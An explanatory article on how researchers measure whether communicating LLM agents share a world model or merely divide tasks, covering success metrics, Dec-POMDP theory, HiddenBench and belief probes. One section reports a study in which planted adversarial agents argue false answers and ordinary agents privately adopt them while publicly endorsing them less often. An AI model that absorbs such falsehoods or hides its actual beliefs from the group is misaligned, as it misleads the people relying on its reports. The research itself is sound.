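# Measuring whether communicating AI agents share a world model or only divide the task

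## Two agents, one task and what each knows

In research on teams of AI agents, belief alignment is the degree to which the agents' beliefs about their surroundings match, for example how closely two agents' pictures of the same house agree. In AI safety, "alignment" more often refers to the match between an AI system's behaviour and human values. Researchers want to measure belief alignment because agents that talk while they work can finish a job in at least two ways. They may tell each other what they find until both hold the same correct picture, or they may agree on who does what and never learn anything about each other's part.

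Most of these agents run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program turns it into an agent by running a loop. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop for simulated household robots. The program writes a prompt with the task, the available actions and a summary of the objects the agent knows of. The model answers with some reasoning and one action, such as Navigate[table_0]. The simulator carries out the action, the program adds the result to the prompt, and the model answers again, up to fifty times. Researchers call agents that act in a physical or simulated space *embodied*. When such agents can talk, a message is text that one agent's model writes and the program adds to the other agent's prompt.

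### One house, four endings

Robots A and B have to tidy a house by moving seven objects from the floors to shelves. A has so far seen a cup, a plate, a lamp and a book. B started at the other end of the house and has seen the same book, a kettle, a toy and a vase. Each robot perceives only what is near it, which researchers call partial observability, and neither can read the other's records. The instruction is only to clear the floors, so A cannot learn from it that there is a kettle.

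The robots might pool their knowledge. A tells B where the cup, plate and lamp are, and B tells A where the kettle, toy and vase are. After that, whichever robot is nearer to an object picks it up.

The two robots might split the rooms. A offers to take the west half if B takes the east half, B agrees, and each clears its own half. When they finish, A still has no record of a kettle. This is task division, in which the robots share out the work and neither needs to know the other's part of the house.

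They might search without sending any messages. Both drive through every room and shelve what they find, often entering a room that the other has just cleared. By the end, each has seen all seven objects.

Or they might share a harmless mistake. They split the rooms, but A also tells B about a clock on the hall shelf that doesn't exist. A's language model made it up, with nothing in the prompt to support it, and now both robots have it on record. Neither needs the hall shelf, so nothing goes wrong. If that had been the last free shelf, B might have left the vase on the floor.

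| Ending | A's record of the kettle, toy and vase | False entries | Objects on shelves | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled knowledge | all three, from B's messages | none | 7 of 7 | yes |
| Split rooms | nothing | none | 7 of 7 | yes |
| Silent search | all three, from A's own search | none | 7 of 7 | yes |
| Harmless mistake | nothing | a clock, in both records | 7 of 7 | yes |

### What a success score leaves out

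The last column is the same for all four endings because the score doesn't directly measure what the robots know. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a large set of simulated household tasks that several later studies use. Each task comes with a small program that checks a list of statements about the house, such as that a plant is on a shelf, and any constraints on their order. The program takes the sequence of simulator states and returns the fraction of statements that hold. It counts the task as a success only if that fraction is 1. The tidy house has seven statements, and all four endings score 7/7. The program doesn't use the robots' records or messages, so a difference in knowledge can change the score only by changing where the objects end up.

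Pooling knowledge can raise the success rate when time is tight, because agents searching silently could run out of steps before the last room. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran something close to a comparison between robots that pool their knowledge and robots that do not. Their two agents send no messages, but in one condition the software merges their object records without error whenever both are in the same room, so each has everything the other has found. Over 1,000 tasks, merging the records changed the success rate from 82.3% to 82.2% with the language model DeepSeek V3.2, from 80.4% to 79.9% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and from 76.0% to 76.9% with the larger of two Llama models. Changes that small are within the noise of a single run. With the smaller Llama model, success fell from 60.9% to 54.3%. The researchers think this happened because new objects kept appearing in the model's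 record with no sign of what the partner was doing with them.

Merging the records did reduce the number of steps per episode, by 25% with Gemini and 23% with DeepSeek, though hardly at all with the larger Llama. Step counts can therefore help distinguish agents that pool their knowledge from agents that search without communicating. They are much less useful for distinguishing pooling from dividing up the rooms, since a sensible division is also quick.

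Other researchers have added measures of teamwork. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECoBench*, score division of labour from the share *s* of completed sub-goals that each of *n* agents achieved:

DOL = (1 − Σ *s*ᵢ²) / (1 − 1/*n*)

If A shelves four objects and B three, the shares are 4/7 and 3/7, and DOL is 48/49, or about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The value is the same whether the robots pooled their knowledge or split the rooms. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a team can succeed while one agent does all the work and the rest idle. It traces backwards from the successful action, using a language model to judge which earlier actions made it possible, and reports contributing actions as a fraction of all actions. The best model completed 52.0% of tasks but scored 0.320 on this measure. A silent search would also score poorly, because many trips achieve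 nothing. *DecArena* (2026), a test of large networks of agents, likewise combines measures of success, collaboration and efficiency to separate targeted collaboration from success through broad or redundant exploration. But a message that gives the kettle's location and one that says "you take the east rooms" can both contribute to success, and counting contributions doesn't show which kind was responsible.

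Single agents raise the same difficulty. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household games, and trained agents complete about 90% of them. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script that visits places such as cupboards and tables in a fixed order and checks only whether the object it needs is there. It solved all 134 games in the test set of unseen rooms. They also blanked out every observation for the strongest trained agent they tested, and it still solved 74.6% of those games, down from 91.8%, because the list of permitted actions revealed where objects were. A high success rate on these games is therefore weak evidence that an agent perceives its surroundings, let alone that two agents share a view of them.

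### Where the question came from

Research on embodied teams developed around scores of this kind. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, judged their talking agents by the share of sub-goals completed in one environment and the number of steps taken in another. A pair of these agents finished household tasks in 57 steps on average, against 111 for a single conventional planning program. Communication did not seem to explain the gap, because performance did not drop significantly when the researchers switched off messages between the AI agents. They attributed this to the fact that talking took time and the models of 2023 did not communicate well enough to make up for it.

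Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) address this gap in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*. They criticize studies of embodied teams for reporting task success, "with few exceptions", without checking whether the communication meant anything. They know of no earlier work on talking agents that measured whether dialogue brings the agents' world models together or "merely enables shallow task-splitting". In their own experiment, talking reduced duplicated actions but lowered task success, which gave the question some urgency.

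One of the exceptions they name, *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021), studied people. Pairs of human players built materials together in the game Minecraft, each with only part of the recipe. Every 75 seconds the game paused and the players answered paired questions. For example, one player said whether they had made blue wool, and the other said whether their partner had. The researchers counted matching answers as common ground, which gave them a measure of agreement that did not depend on whether the pair finished the task.

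More recent work on AI teams has mostly kept to the older practice, with additions. *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) reports completion, success, steps, rounds of replanning and the number of times the agents talked. It also includes a baseline of silent agents, which have no communication channel. With the smallest of the four language models tested, the silent agents succeeded in 62% of tasks and the four kinds of talking agent in 49% to 57%. With another model, Qwen-3-14B, the silent agents succeeded in 64% and the paper's own talking agents in 74%, but those talking agents had also received extra training, so the gain can't be attributed to communication alone. Counting conversational turns also doesn't measure what the agents learned from them.

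The MECoBench experiments come closer to examining what agents tell each other. Liu and colleagues found that removing communication consistently made teams perform worse, which fits poorly with the 2023 result and suggests that newer models benefit more from communicating. They also sorted the agents' behaviour by keyword. Agents that could move freely through the whole home announced plans in 75.6% of cases and reported relevant objects they had found in 25.9%. When each agent had its own zone and had to hand objects over, the figures were 86.3% and 16.3%. That looks more like splitting the rooms than pooling knowledge, but it isn't proof, because by default the agents began with a list of places where the objects might be and so had less reason to report them.

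It is also hard to tell from the score why a team failed a task. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements for success: the form of communication must preserve the necessary information, the sender must pick out the relevant evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly. In one example, the team has to predict whether a delivered connector matches the required one. One agent knows the type delivered and the other knows the type required, and each is equally likely to be either of two types. If the agents exchange only their estimates of the probability of a match, both correctly report 50% whatever they have seen, so neither learns anything from the other.

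### What counts as knowing

Measuring more than task success requires defining what it means for robot A to "know" about the kettle. The usual term for this knowledge, *world model*, has two meanings. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey, divides the field between understanding the world and predicting its future. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026) makes the same distinction, between a view of the world model as mainly a representation of what exists now and how it is related, and a view of it as mainly a simulator that generates possible futures. The team thinks a good world model needs both.

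The measures of belief alignment in household tasks use a limited version of the first meaning. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's set-up, each agent keeps a private *world graph*, a tree that runs from the house to its rooms, the furniture in them and the objects on or in the furniture. Objects can also have a state, such as clean or filled. A's graph can record that the cup is on the kitchen floor, but not what happens if A drops the cup. Such a record can also go out of date because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a partner may move things without the agent noticing.

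Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also use "belief" in a modest sense. An agent's *observation set* contains what it has seen for itself, and its *belief set* adds whatever its partner has mentioned. Once B mentions the kettle, the kettle is in A's belief set, even if B was wrong or A's language model makes no use of the information. This is simpler than a belief in the mathematics of decisions under partial observability, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world that the agent revises as observations come in.

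### Genuine and shallow as testable claims

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür contrast "genuine" alignment with "superficial coordination". One can restate this contrast as claims that an experiment could refute, even though the terms sound like judgments.

Genuine alignment might mean that the robots' records match because of what they told each other. Comparing the final records is not enough to show this, since both robots also know about all seven objects after the silent search. The test is to run the same task without messages and see how much of the match disappears. Genuine alignment might also mean that the matching entries are true, which would rule out the clock. A stricter reading also requires the information to affect what the receiver does.

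The claim that coordination is shallow could also turn out to be false. It implies that A could not say where the kettle was if asked, and that the team would do just as well if its messages contained only room assignments.

It is harder to say how much of the agents' knowledge must match. Theorists of human teamwork use the term "shared mental models" for compatible understandings of the work, the surroundings and one another. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) notes that these models do not require total overlap of knowledge. Robots that split the rooms do share one belief, that A has the west half and B the east. This belief is about the team rather than the house, but some would argue that it is all they need for tidying.

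The difference would show if B's battery died with the kettle, toy and vase still on the floor. After pooling, A could drive straight to the kettle, but after a split it would know only that the east half was B's job and would have to start searching.

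## Why partial observability makes agreement a real test

If the house had a camera on every ceiling and both robots received all the pictures, A and B would have the same record of all seven objects before either sent a message, and their records would keep matching whatever they talked about. A match is evidence about communication only if the robots could have ended up with different beliefs. Experiments on belief alignment therefore hide part of the surroundings from each agent.

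### The Dec-POMDP

The standard mathematical description of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It comes from Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2000. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' actions, whatever happened earlier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, which dates from 2004, write the two-agent version with these components:

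- *S* is a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. A state of the tidy house gives the positions of both robots and all seven objects.
- *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the actions open to each agent, such as driving to a room or picking up the cup.
- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) is the probability that state *s* turns into state *s*′ when the agents take actions *a*₁ and *a*₂.
- *R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) is the reward, which goes to the team as a whole. The robots might get a point for each shelved object and lose a little for each step. Since they share the reward, neither gains by misleading the other.
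- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the observations each agent can have.
- *O*(*o*₁, *o*₂ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) is the probability that one agent observes *o*₁ and the other *o*₂ after the move from *s* to *s*′.
- *T* is the number of steps before the process ends, called the horizon.

An agent's policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent could have had so far. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. A's policy depends only on what A has observed, and A has at best a set of probabilities for everything else, including where B is and what B has seen.

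A Dec-POMDP is fully observable, as with the ceiling cameras, if each agent's own observation determines the state. Both agents can then work out the same *s*′, so their beliefs match without any communication. A Dec-POMDP is *jointly* fully observable if the two observations together determine the state, even if neither does alone. The tidy house is close to this second case, because A and B have seen all seven objects between them, though neither has seen all seven.

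The basic model has no messages. Goldman and Zilberstein add a set of possible messages, Σ, and a cost for sending each one. Each agent then needs a policy for what to send as well as for how to act.

### How hard it is to plan apart

Bernstein and colleagues asked whether there is a joint policy with an expected reward of at least *K* within *T* steps. They proved that answering this is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided *T* is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and "complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. No algorithm can answer every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential).

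Goldman and Zilberstein calculate that one agent has |*A*| raised to the power |Ω|^*T* possible policies. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, an agent has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or more than 10³⁰⁸.

The proof uses a puzzle with an enormous grid, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may lie next to each other. Each of two agents receives a random position on the grid, without learning the other's, and names a tile for its own position. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring positions. The only way to be sure of never losing a point is to settle on a complete valid tiling beforehand, and deciding whether one exists is itself NEXP-complete. Agents that had settled on one would give perfectly consistent answers without exchanging a message.

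Free communication makes planning much easier. Pynadath and Tambe (2011, originally from 2002) proved in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that when agents can send their whole observation at no cost, always sending it is at least as good as any other policy, because partners who receive everything can still act as they would have acted on less. The team can then plan like a single agent with everyone's observations.

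| Who plans, and with what | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| One agent that observes the state | P-complete (polynomial time is enough) |
| One agent that observes part of it | PSPACE-complete (polynomial memory is enough) |
| Two or more agents, no messages | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents, messages that may cost something | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents, free messages | PSPACE-complete |
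| The same, if pooled observations determine the state | P-complete |

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür argue that dialogue ought to help household robots because it lowers the problem's complexity from NEXP to PSPACE, a result they credit to Goldman and Zilberstein. Goldman and Zilberstein's own conclusion is more guarded. They find that the problem drops to P-complete if messages reveal the full state and carry no penalty. If messages do carry a penalty, the worst case is as hard as with no messages at all, because the penalty may be too high to justify sending any. The easier result doesn't apply to one of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's two set-ups, because sending a message there uses up the sender's turn.

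Another of Goldman and Zilberstein's theorems bears on the choice between pooling knowledge and dividing the task. Suppose that pooled observations determine the state, agents always exchange messages in both directions, and every message carries the same penalty. Then no language allows a better result than agents reporting what they observe. The alternatives Goldman and Zilberstein list include commitments, such as "I'll take the west half", and instructions, such as "you take the east half". A team never needs either under these conditions, because two agents with the same full picture and the same policies already know who should do what. The theorem no longer holds if a short assignment carries a smaller penalty than a full report.

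In practice, a team can alternate between exchanging observations and following separate single-agent plans. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011), which dates from 2008, describes agents that do this, communicating again when the benefit outweighs the penalty for communicating. This approach is far easier to compute than the best joint policy, but in general it only approximates that policy.

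We can infer little from these results about how real agents behave. They concern the hardest cases, and some families of problems are much easier. If neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other observes, and pooled observations determine the state, the difficulty falls to NP-complete, which means that solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. With a single goal state, equal action costs and no communication, it falls further, to P-complete. Two robots clearing separate halves of a house may well face one of these easier problems. The theorems also assume a planner that has *P*, *O* and *R* in full and wants the best possible policy, whereas a language-model agent improvises from a prompt and usually needs only a policy that works. They further assume that messages arrive intact and mean the same to both agents. So robots may succeed without communicating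 despite the hardness results, and the free-communication results don't show that robots which talk have pooled any information.

### Agreement that no message produced

Hiding part of the house gives the robots something to tell each other. Even if their records later match, the cause may be something other than their communication.

The simplest alternative explanation for agreement is that the agents explored the same places. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's silent agents ended with an overlap of 0.92 out of 1 just by exploring the same house.

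Agents can also agree because they received the same instructions. One example task in the same study begins "Place the green apple on the kitchen counter". Both robots receive that sentence, so both would answer yes if asked whether the house contains an apple, and neither would have learned it from the other.

Agents can learn from watching each other, which Goldman and Zilberstein call indirect communication. In their running example, two robots have to meet on a grid where some sites have room for only one. A robot on such a site knows its partner is somewhere else. The robots could also agree in advance to meet at one place if the first sees the second at a certain location, and at another place if not. If both can see whether the sun is shining, they can use that to choose where to meet. In the tidy house, A might watch B carry the kettle across the hall.

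Two copies of the same language model are likely to make the same guess about where people keep a kettle, and such guesses can look like shared knowledge. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from experiments in which pairs of agents had to solve mazes together. The odds of a disagreement were lower when both agents ran on the same model, with an odds ratio of 0.60 after accounting for differences such as model strength. That fits the idea of shared habits, but the researchers counted disputes in the conversation, and agents can hold different beliefs without ever finding out.

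The last source of agreement is the software. Szlatincsán and colleagues merged their robots' object records on purpose. A program could do the same by accident, for instance by keeping one object list for both agents or by adding one agent's observations to the other's prompt. The records would then agree perfectly, but not because of the dialogue.

### Four controls

These alternatives suggest what an experiment has to include before agreement counts as evidence of communication.

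- The agents should start with different knowledge. If they have no object in common at the start, any later match must have arisen during the run. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür start their agents in different rooms with world graphs they describe as disjoint, but they also mention that both agents begin with the layout of the rooms. Only the movable objects are really unshared, so a measure that also counts rooms starts above zero.
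- The experiment should include a silent baseline, to show how much agreement comes from exploring, reading the instructions, watching and guessing alike, and from any leak in the software that doesn't depend on messages. The comparison isn't perfect, because talking changes where agents go. An agent that hears what is in the kitchen may never visit it.
- One agent should attempt the task with all the information. If it fails, the task is too hard, and a team's failure says little about how the team communicates.
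- No agent should be able to succeed alone with what it starts with. Otherwise a team can succeed without anything passing between its members.

The last of these is easy to get wrong, because agents can depend on each other's abilities without depending on each other's knowledge. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür pair a four-legged robot with a humanoid, let only the humanoid clean, fill, pour and switch things on, and conclude that neither can do the tasks alone. But the humanoid can perform every action they list for the four-legged robot, so with enough time it could apparently search the house and finish the tasks alone.

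### HiddenBench

Psychologists have had a cleaner design, the *hidden profile* task, since the 1980s. A group has to choose between options, and the facts that everyone has point to a wrong one. Other facts, each given to only one member, show which option is right when the group combines them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language-model agents.

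In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village: over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. All four have the same seven facts. Both towns have shelter ready, while the school on the hill lacks privacy and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
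- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Before anyone speaks, any two agents already share seven of the nine facts they hold between them, so they start with a great deal of agreement, but it favors a wrong answer.

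Li and colleagues designed three of the tasks by hand, adapted five from earlier studies of people, and had the language model GPT-4.1 write 200 more. They tested each generated task on GPT-4.1 agents, ten times with all the facts and ten times with the facts divided up, and recorded each agent's choice before any discussion. They kept the 57 tasks on which agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with full information and at most 20% of the time without it. These thresholds ensure two of the controls, but only for GPT-4.1: the task must be solvable with all the facts and almost unsolvable with one agent's share. Across the models they tested next, accuracy with full information ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%.

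They tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. After discussion, agents with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below its score with full information. Discussion made no difference with GPT-5-Nano. All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents would score.

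People also find these tasks hard. Li and colleagues recruited 96 participants, who worked on the three hand-designed tasks in groups of four with 15 minutes to chat.

| Share of correct choices on three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Divided facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

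GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts but worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed a little over half the gap for people and less than a third of it for the model. This comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks.

To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent in 18 tasks put all its information in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. So the agents could use the facts once they had them, but had failed to bring them out in discussion. In weaker groups, agents soon agreed on the option that the shared facts favoured and ended the discussion before the decisive facts came up. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. Accuracy on the three hand-designed tasks peaked at 15 rounds and had fallen again by 20.

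Li and colleagues attribute this to a failure to reason about what others might know, but the forced-disclosure test doesn't quite show that. The instructions also limited each reply to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged agents from volunteering facts, although 15 rounds left plenty of room for each agent to add one. On the three hand-designed tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy to only 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. If the agents' only problem were not realizing that others lacked their facts, the first prompt should have raised accuracy more.

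A short procedure worked much better than either prompt. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then all the agents summed up the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks used to test forced disclosure, this procedure raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%.

Agents can't succeed on HiddenBench by dividing the work, because they have only one decision to make. A high score is therefore good evidence that a team can pool what it knows. It doesn't show whether the same team would do so in a house, where it could also split up the rooms.

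### Two halves of a maze

The agents in Davidson and colleagues' experiments can see exactly what information they lack, whereas those in HiddenBench don't know that anything is missing. Two agents each get a copy of the same 6×6 maze with about half the squares replaced by question marks, and the two copies together give the complete map. The agents can talk in any format for up to 50 turns, but both must agree to a move before it counts. A separate language model then extracts the route from the conversation. If the shortest route has length *a* and the agents stop at distance *b* from the goal, they score (*a* − *b*)/*a*, so stopping two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

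The study has two solo controls. A single agent gets the complete map in one, and in the other it gets both half-covered copies and has to combine them itself. The second control matters because a team could communicate well and still fail because its agents are bad at merging maps. Of the 32 models, about half solved the complete maze almost perfectly, and about a third did significantly worse with the two half-maps. When each model worked with a copy of itself, nearly all scored lower than they had alone. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller GPT-4.1-mini could both solve the mazes alone, but pairs of o3 scored 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

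Some of the loss came from agents misreading facts their partners passed on. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second took them as column and row. The start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where the order makes no difference, so neither agent noticed at first. By contrast, o3 opened by stating its coordinate system and listing every square it could see. One such opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of two weaker models that then continued without it.

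A good score still doesn't prove that the agents shared a map. They only needed to agree about the squares on their route, and some pairs asked about just the next square before each step.

### Full information, with and without discussion

A third benchmark shows a weakness in the full-information control. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, built 180 tasks in which agents with different information plan a menu or assign jobs, and scored each decision as a percentage of the best possible one. They also gave a single agent everyone's information and had it decide in one go. On the simplest menus, GPT-4.1-mini scored 12.1 as a team and 94.6 as a single informed agent, so its difficulty there clearly came from working through conversation. On job assignment, the team scored higher, with 49.7 against the informed agent's 40.5.

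Having less information should not help in itself, but the team had up to six rounds to notice mistakes and the single agent had none. Wang and colleagues therefore added a condition in which every agent had all the information and the agents still discussed the decision. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 55.0, 14.5 points more than the single informed agent scored without discussion and only 5.3 more than the team with divided information. GPT-5.1 gained more from full information (15.3 points) than from discussion (3.9). An experimenter who compared the team only with the single informed agent would have wrongly concluded that dividing the information helped GPT-4.1-mini.

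## How to find out what an agent believes

Suppose B has told A that the kettle is in the east bedroom. To compare the two robots' beliefs about the kettle, a researcher first needs to find out what A now believes. The researcher could look up what A has seen and heard, ask A in private, watch where A goes when it needs the kettle, or examine the numbers inside A's language model. These methods can give different results, because B's message may have no effect on A's model, or the model may encode the message and still send A to the kitchen.

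### Keeping a log

The simplest method is bookkeeping, in which the software logs what each agent has seen and been told. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's belief sets, built from world graphs, are logs of this kind. Bookkeeping is exact, takes little computation, and doesn't disturb the agent. It assumes that an agent believes everything in its log and nothing else.

A log of what an agent was shown can overstate what it has taken in. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play many-round games with the full history in the prompt. In round 15, they tried to recover each of the opponent's earlier moves from Llama 3.1 70B's internal state. The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, and those from the middle rounds were the hardest. Information that is hard to recover isn't necessarily lost, but the model apparently doesn't give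 every move the same weight, as a log does.

A log can also leave out things the agent believes. For example, A may assume that kettles are in kitchens before anyone has mentioned a kettle. A log doesn't show how the agent understood a message either. One of Davidson and colleagues' maze agents read "row, column" as "column, row", so a log would have contained the right coordinates while the agent had the wrong square in mind.

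### Asking in private

A private probe is a question that one agent answers without the other agents seeing the answer. The question can cover the agent's whole world model. In *Theory of Space* (2026), an agent explores a space and, after every step, writes a fixed-format map of all the objects it has observed. The researchers score the maps for correctness and stability. If agents A and B each wrote such a map, one could compare the two entry by entry.

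Private probes suit language-model agents because a researcher can copy an agent's prompt, add a question, read the answer and discard the copy without affecting the rest of the run. The method assumes that the answer reflects the information the agent uses when it acts. But answering a question and choosing an action are separate computations, and the question's wording may lead the agent to guess or to summarize the conversation.

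Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, measured how far agents' private answers differ from what they say in a group. Ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes* (John Wyndham), for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the agents had instructions to argue for a false answer, in this case Muriel Spark, and the others received no warning. After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call that included the last five rounds of conversation. Another language model labelled each private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and each public message as endorsing the false answer, rejecting it, hedging or ignoring it.

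Across six models and three sets of questions, only 0.6% of agents ended with the false answer when nobody argued for it, compared with 44.8% when one adversary did and 60.5% when three did. Huang and colleagues also compared private answers with public messages in "exposed" turns, those that an ordinary agent took after an adversary had spoken. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of exposed turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one group, adversaries argued that Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies instead of Amsterdam. An agent called Grace answered "Orchies" in private before and after a round, but its public message in that round only asked why the two answers differed.

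Only a small part of this gap could come from agents that spoke, heard a later speaker and then changed their answer. In 87.7% of the turns where an agent's private answer was false after the round, the agent had already given that answer before the round.

The private answers could also have been recall rather than belief, because agents had originally been told to draw on their knowledge and on the discussion and may have repeated what the group had said. Huang and colleagues therefore used the saved transcripts to ask the same agents new questions at the same moments. When asked what they themselves believed and explicitly allowed to disagree with the group, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the truth in 9.1% of cases. The result was the same when the researchers hid which earlier messages were the agent's own, so a wish to stay consistent doesn't explain it. The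 agents could also tell the group's view from their own. Of those that said the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7% gave the true answer as their own.

These checks make it unlikely that most of the false answers were summaries of the discussion. They don't show that the agents would have acted on their answers, because nothing depended on what they answered. The false answers also came from the conversation in the prompt, since the same agents gave them only 0.2% of the time before the discussion began. If these are beliefs, they belong to a model together with its prompt, not to the model alone. The researchers acknowledge that the public figure of 19.7% may be somewhat low because implicit endorsements are easy to miss.

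### Questions that bring out a disagreement

Huang and colleagues knew which question to ask, but when agents plan a job together, it may not be obvious where their views differ. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code. The lead means an old library for the programming language Lua, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch. Both think they have agreed, and nothing in the conversation suggests otherwise.

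The paper defines such cases formally. After a dialogue τ, participant *i* would make a commitment *c*ᵢ(ι) on each issue ι, such as which library to learn. The commitment depends on the transcript and on the participant's public role, private goals and unstated assumptions. If *I* is the set of issues at stake, the hidden disagreements are

*M*(τ) = {ι ∈ *I* : *c*ᵢ(ι) ≠ *c*ⱼ(ι) for some *i* ≠ *j*}

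An illusion of alignment occurs when a dialogue ends in apparent agreement but *M*(τ) isn't empty. If A agrees to take the west half of the house and B the east half, but each thinks the hall is in the other's half, the hall is in *M*(τ).

A language model reads the transcript and the participants' public roles, then writes a few multiple-choice questions to find these disagreements. Each participant answers separately. Two participants disagree if they choose different options, so no judge has to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

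Liu and colleagues tested this on 300 artificial dialogues in which they had planted disagreements, with a language model playing the participants. They scored each question-writing model by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of its questions exposed a real disagreement) and recall (how many of the planted disagreements it found). The best of nine existing models, GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the newest, scored 49.5%. It scored 32.2% when it had to list the disagreements without asking the participants anything. Its main problem seems to have been missing information, because its score rose to 82.0% when it could read the participants' private goals and assumptions. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 51.8%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over GPT-5.4.

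In another test, on 18 real working meetings with 43 people, the trained model's questions revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they had not voiced, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. The total number of unvoiced disagreements is unknown, because nobody could count the ones that no question addressed.

The questions also helped teams of AI agents. When the answers revealed a disagreement, the agents held an extra round of discussion. On HiddenBench's 65 tasks, teams of small Qwen3-8B agents went from 24.6% correct to 35.4%, or seven more tasks. Telling the agents to reconsider whether they disagreed raised the score only to 26.2%. Questions from an untrained Qwen3-8B led to nearly as much extra discussion as the trained model's questions, but the score reached only 27.7%. This suggests that the content of the questions mattered more than the extra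 discussion. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents gained 7.6 points on HiddenBench and 2.7 on a set of programming tasks.

Comparing answers in this way shows where the agents differ, but not whether their answers are correct. If A and B both have the nonexistent clock on record, they will choose the same option.

### Asking agents how well they understand each other

Some researchers ask agents to rate their shared understanding. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts four classic experiments on human teamwork for AI agents, including a hidden profile task in which three agents with different information vote for a candidate, discuss the choice and vote again. After every action, each agent describes what it thinks the team is doing and what it plans to do next. The researchers also obtain from these answers the agent's rating, between 0 and 1, of how confident it is that the team shares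 an understanding of the task.

| Model | Correct final votes | Reported shared understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 | 66.7% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0.93 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% | 0.83 |

The Llama-4 agents all voted wrongly and the GPT-5.5 agents all voted correctly, yet their ratings were almost identical. The evidence is thin, since every vote percentage in this task is a multiple of a third, so each may come from a single group of three agents. Still, the Llama-4 team gave a rating of 0.94 without casting one correct vote, so a high rating clearly doesn't establish accuracy. The Llama-4 agents may have been right that they shared an understanding, even though that understanding was mistaken.

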